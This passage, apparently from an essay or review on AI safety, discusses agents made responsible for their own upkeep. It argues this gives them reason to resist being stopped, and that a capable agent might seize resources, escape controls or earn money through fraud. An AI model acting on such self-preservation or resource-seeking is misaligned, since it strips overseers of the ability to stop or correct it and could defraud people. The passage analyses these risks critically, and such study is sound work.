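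Making a system responsible for its own upkeep gives it a further reason to resist being stopped. Man and colleagues recognise the danger of robots designed to preserve themselves, and suggest giving them enough feeling to have empathy. Masumori and colleagues hope that agents which depend on people for money, accounts and repairs will find it worthwhile to cooperate. They report that their agents have not tried to seize resources or escape their controls, but these agents could hardly earn anything, so this is weak evidence about more capable systems. Dependence gives people leverage only while an agent has no better way to get what it needs, and a capable agent might make money faster through fraud than by selling essays.
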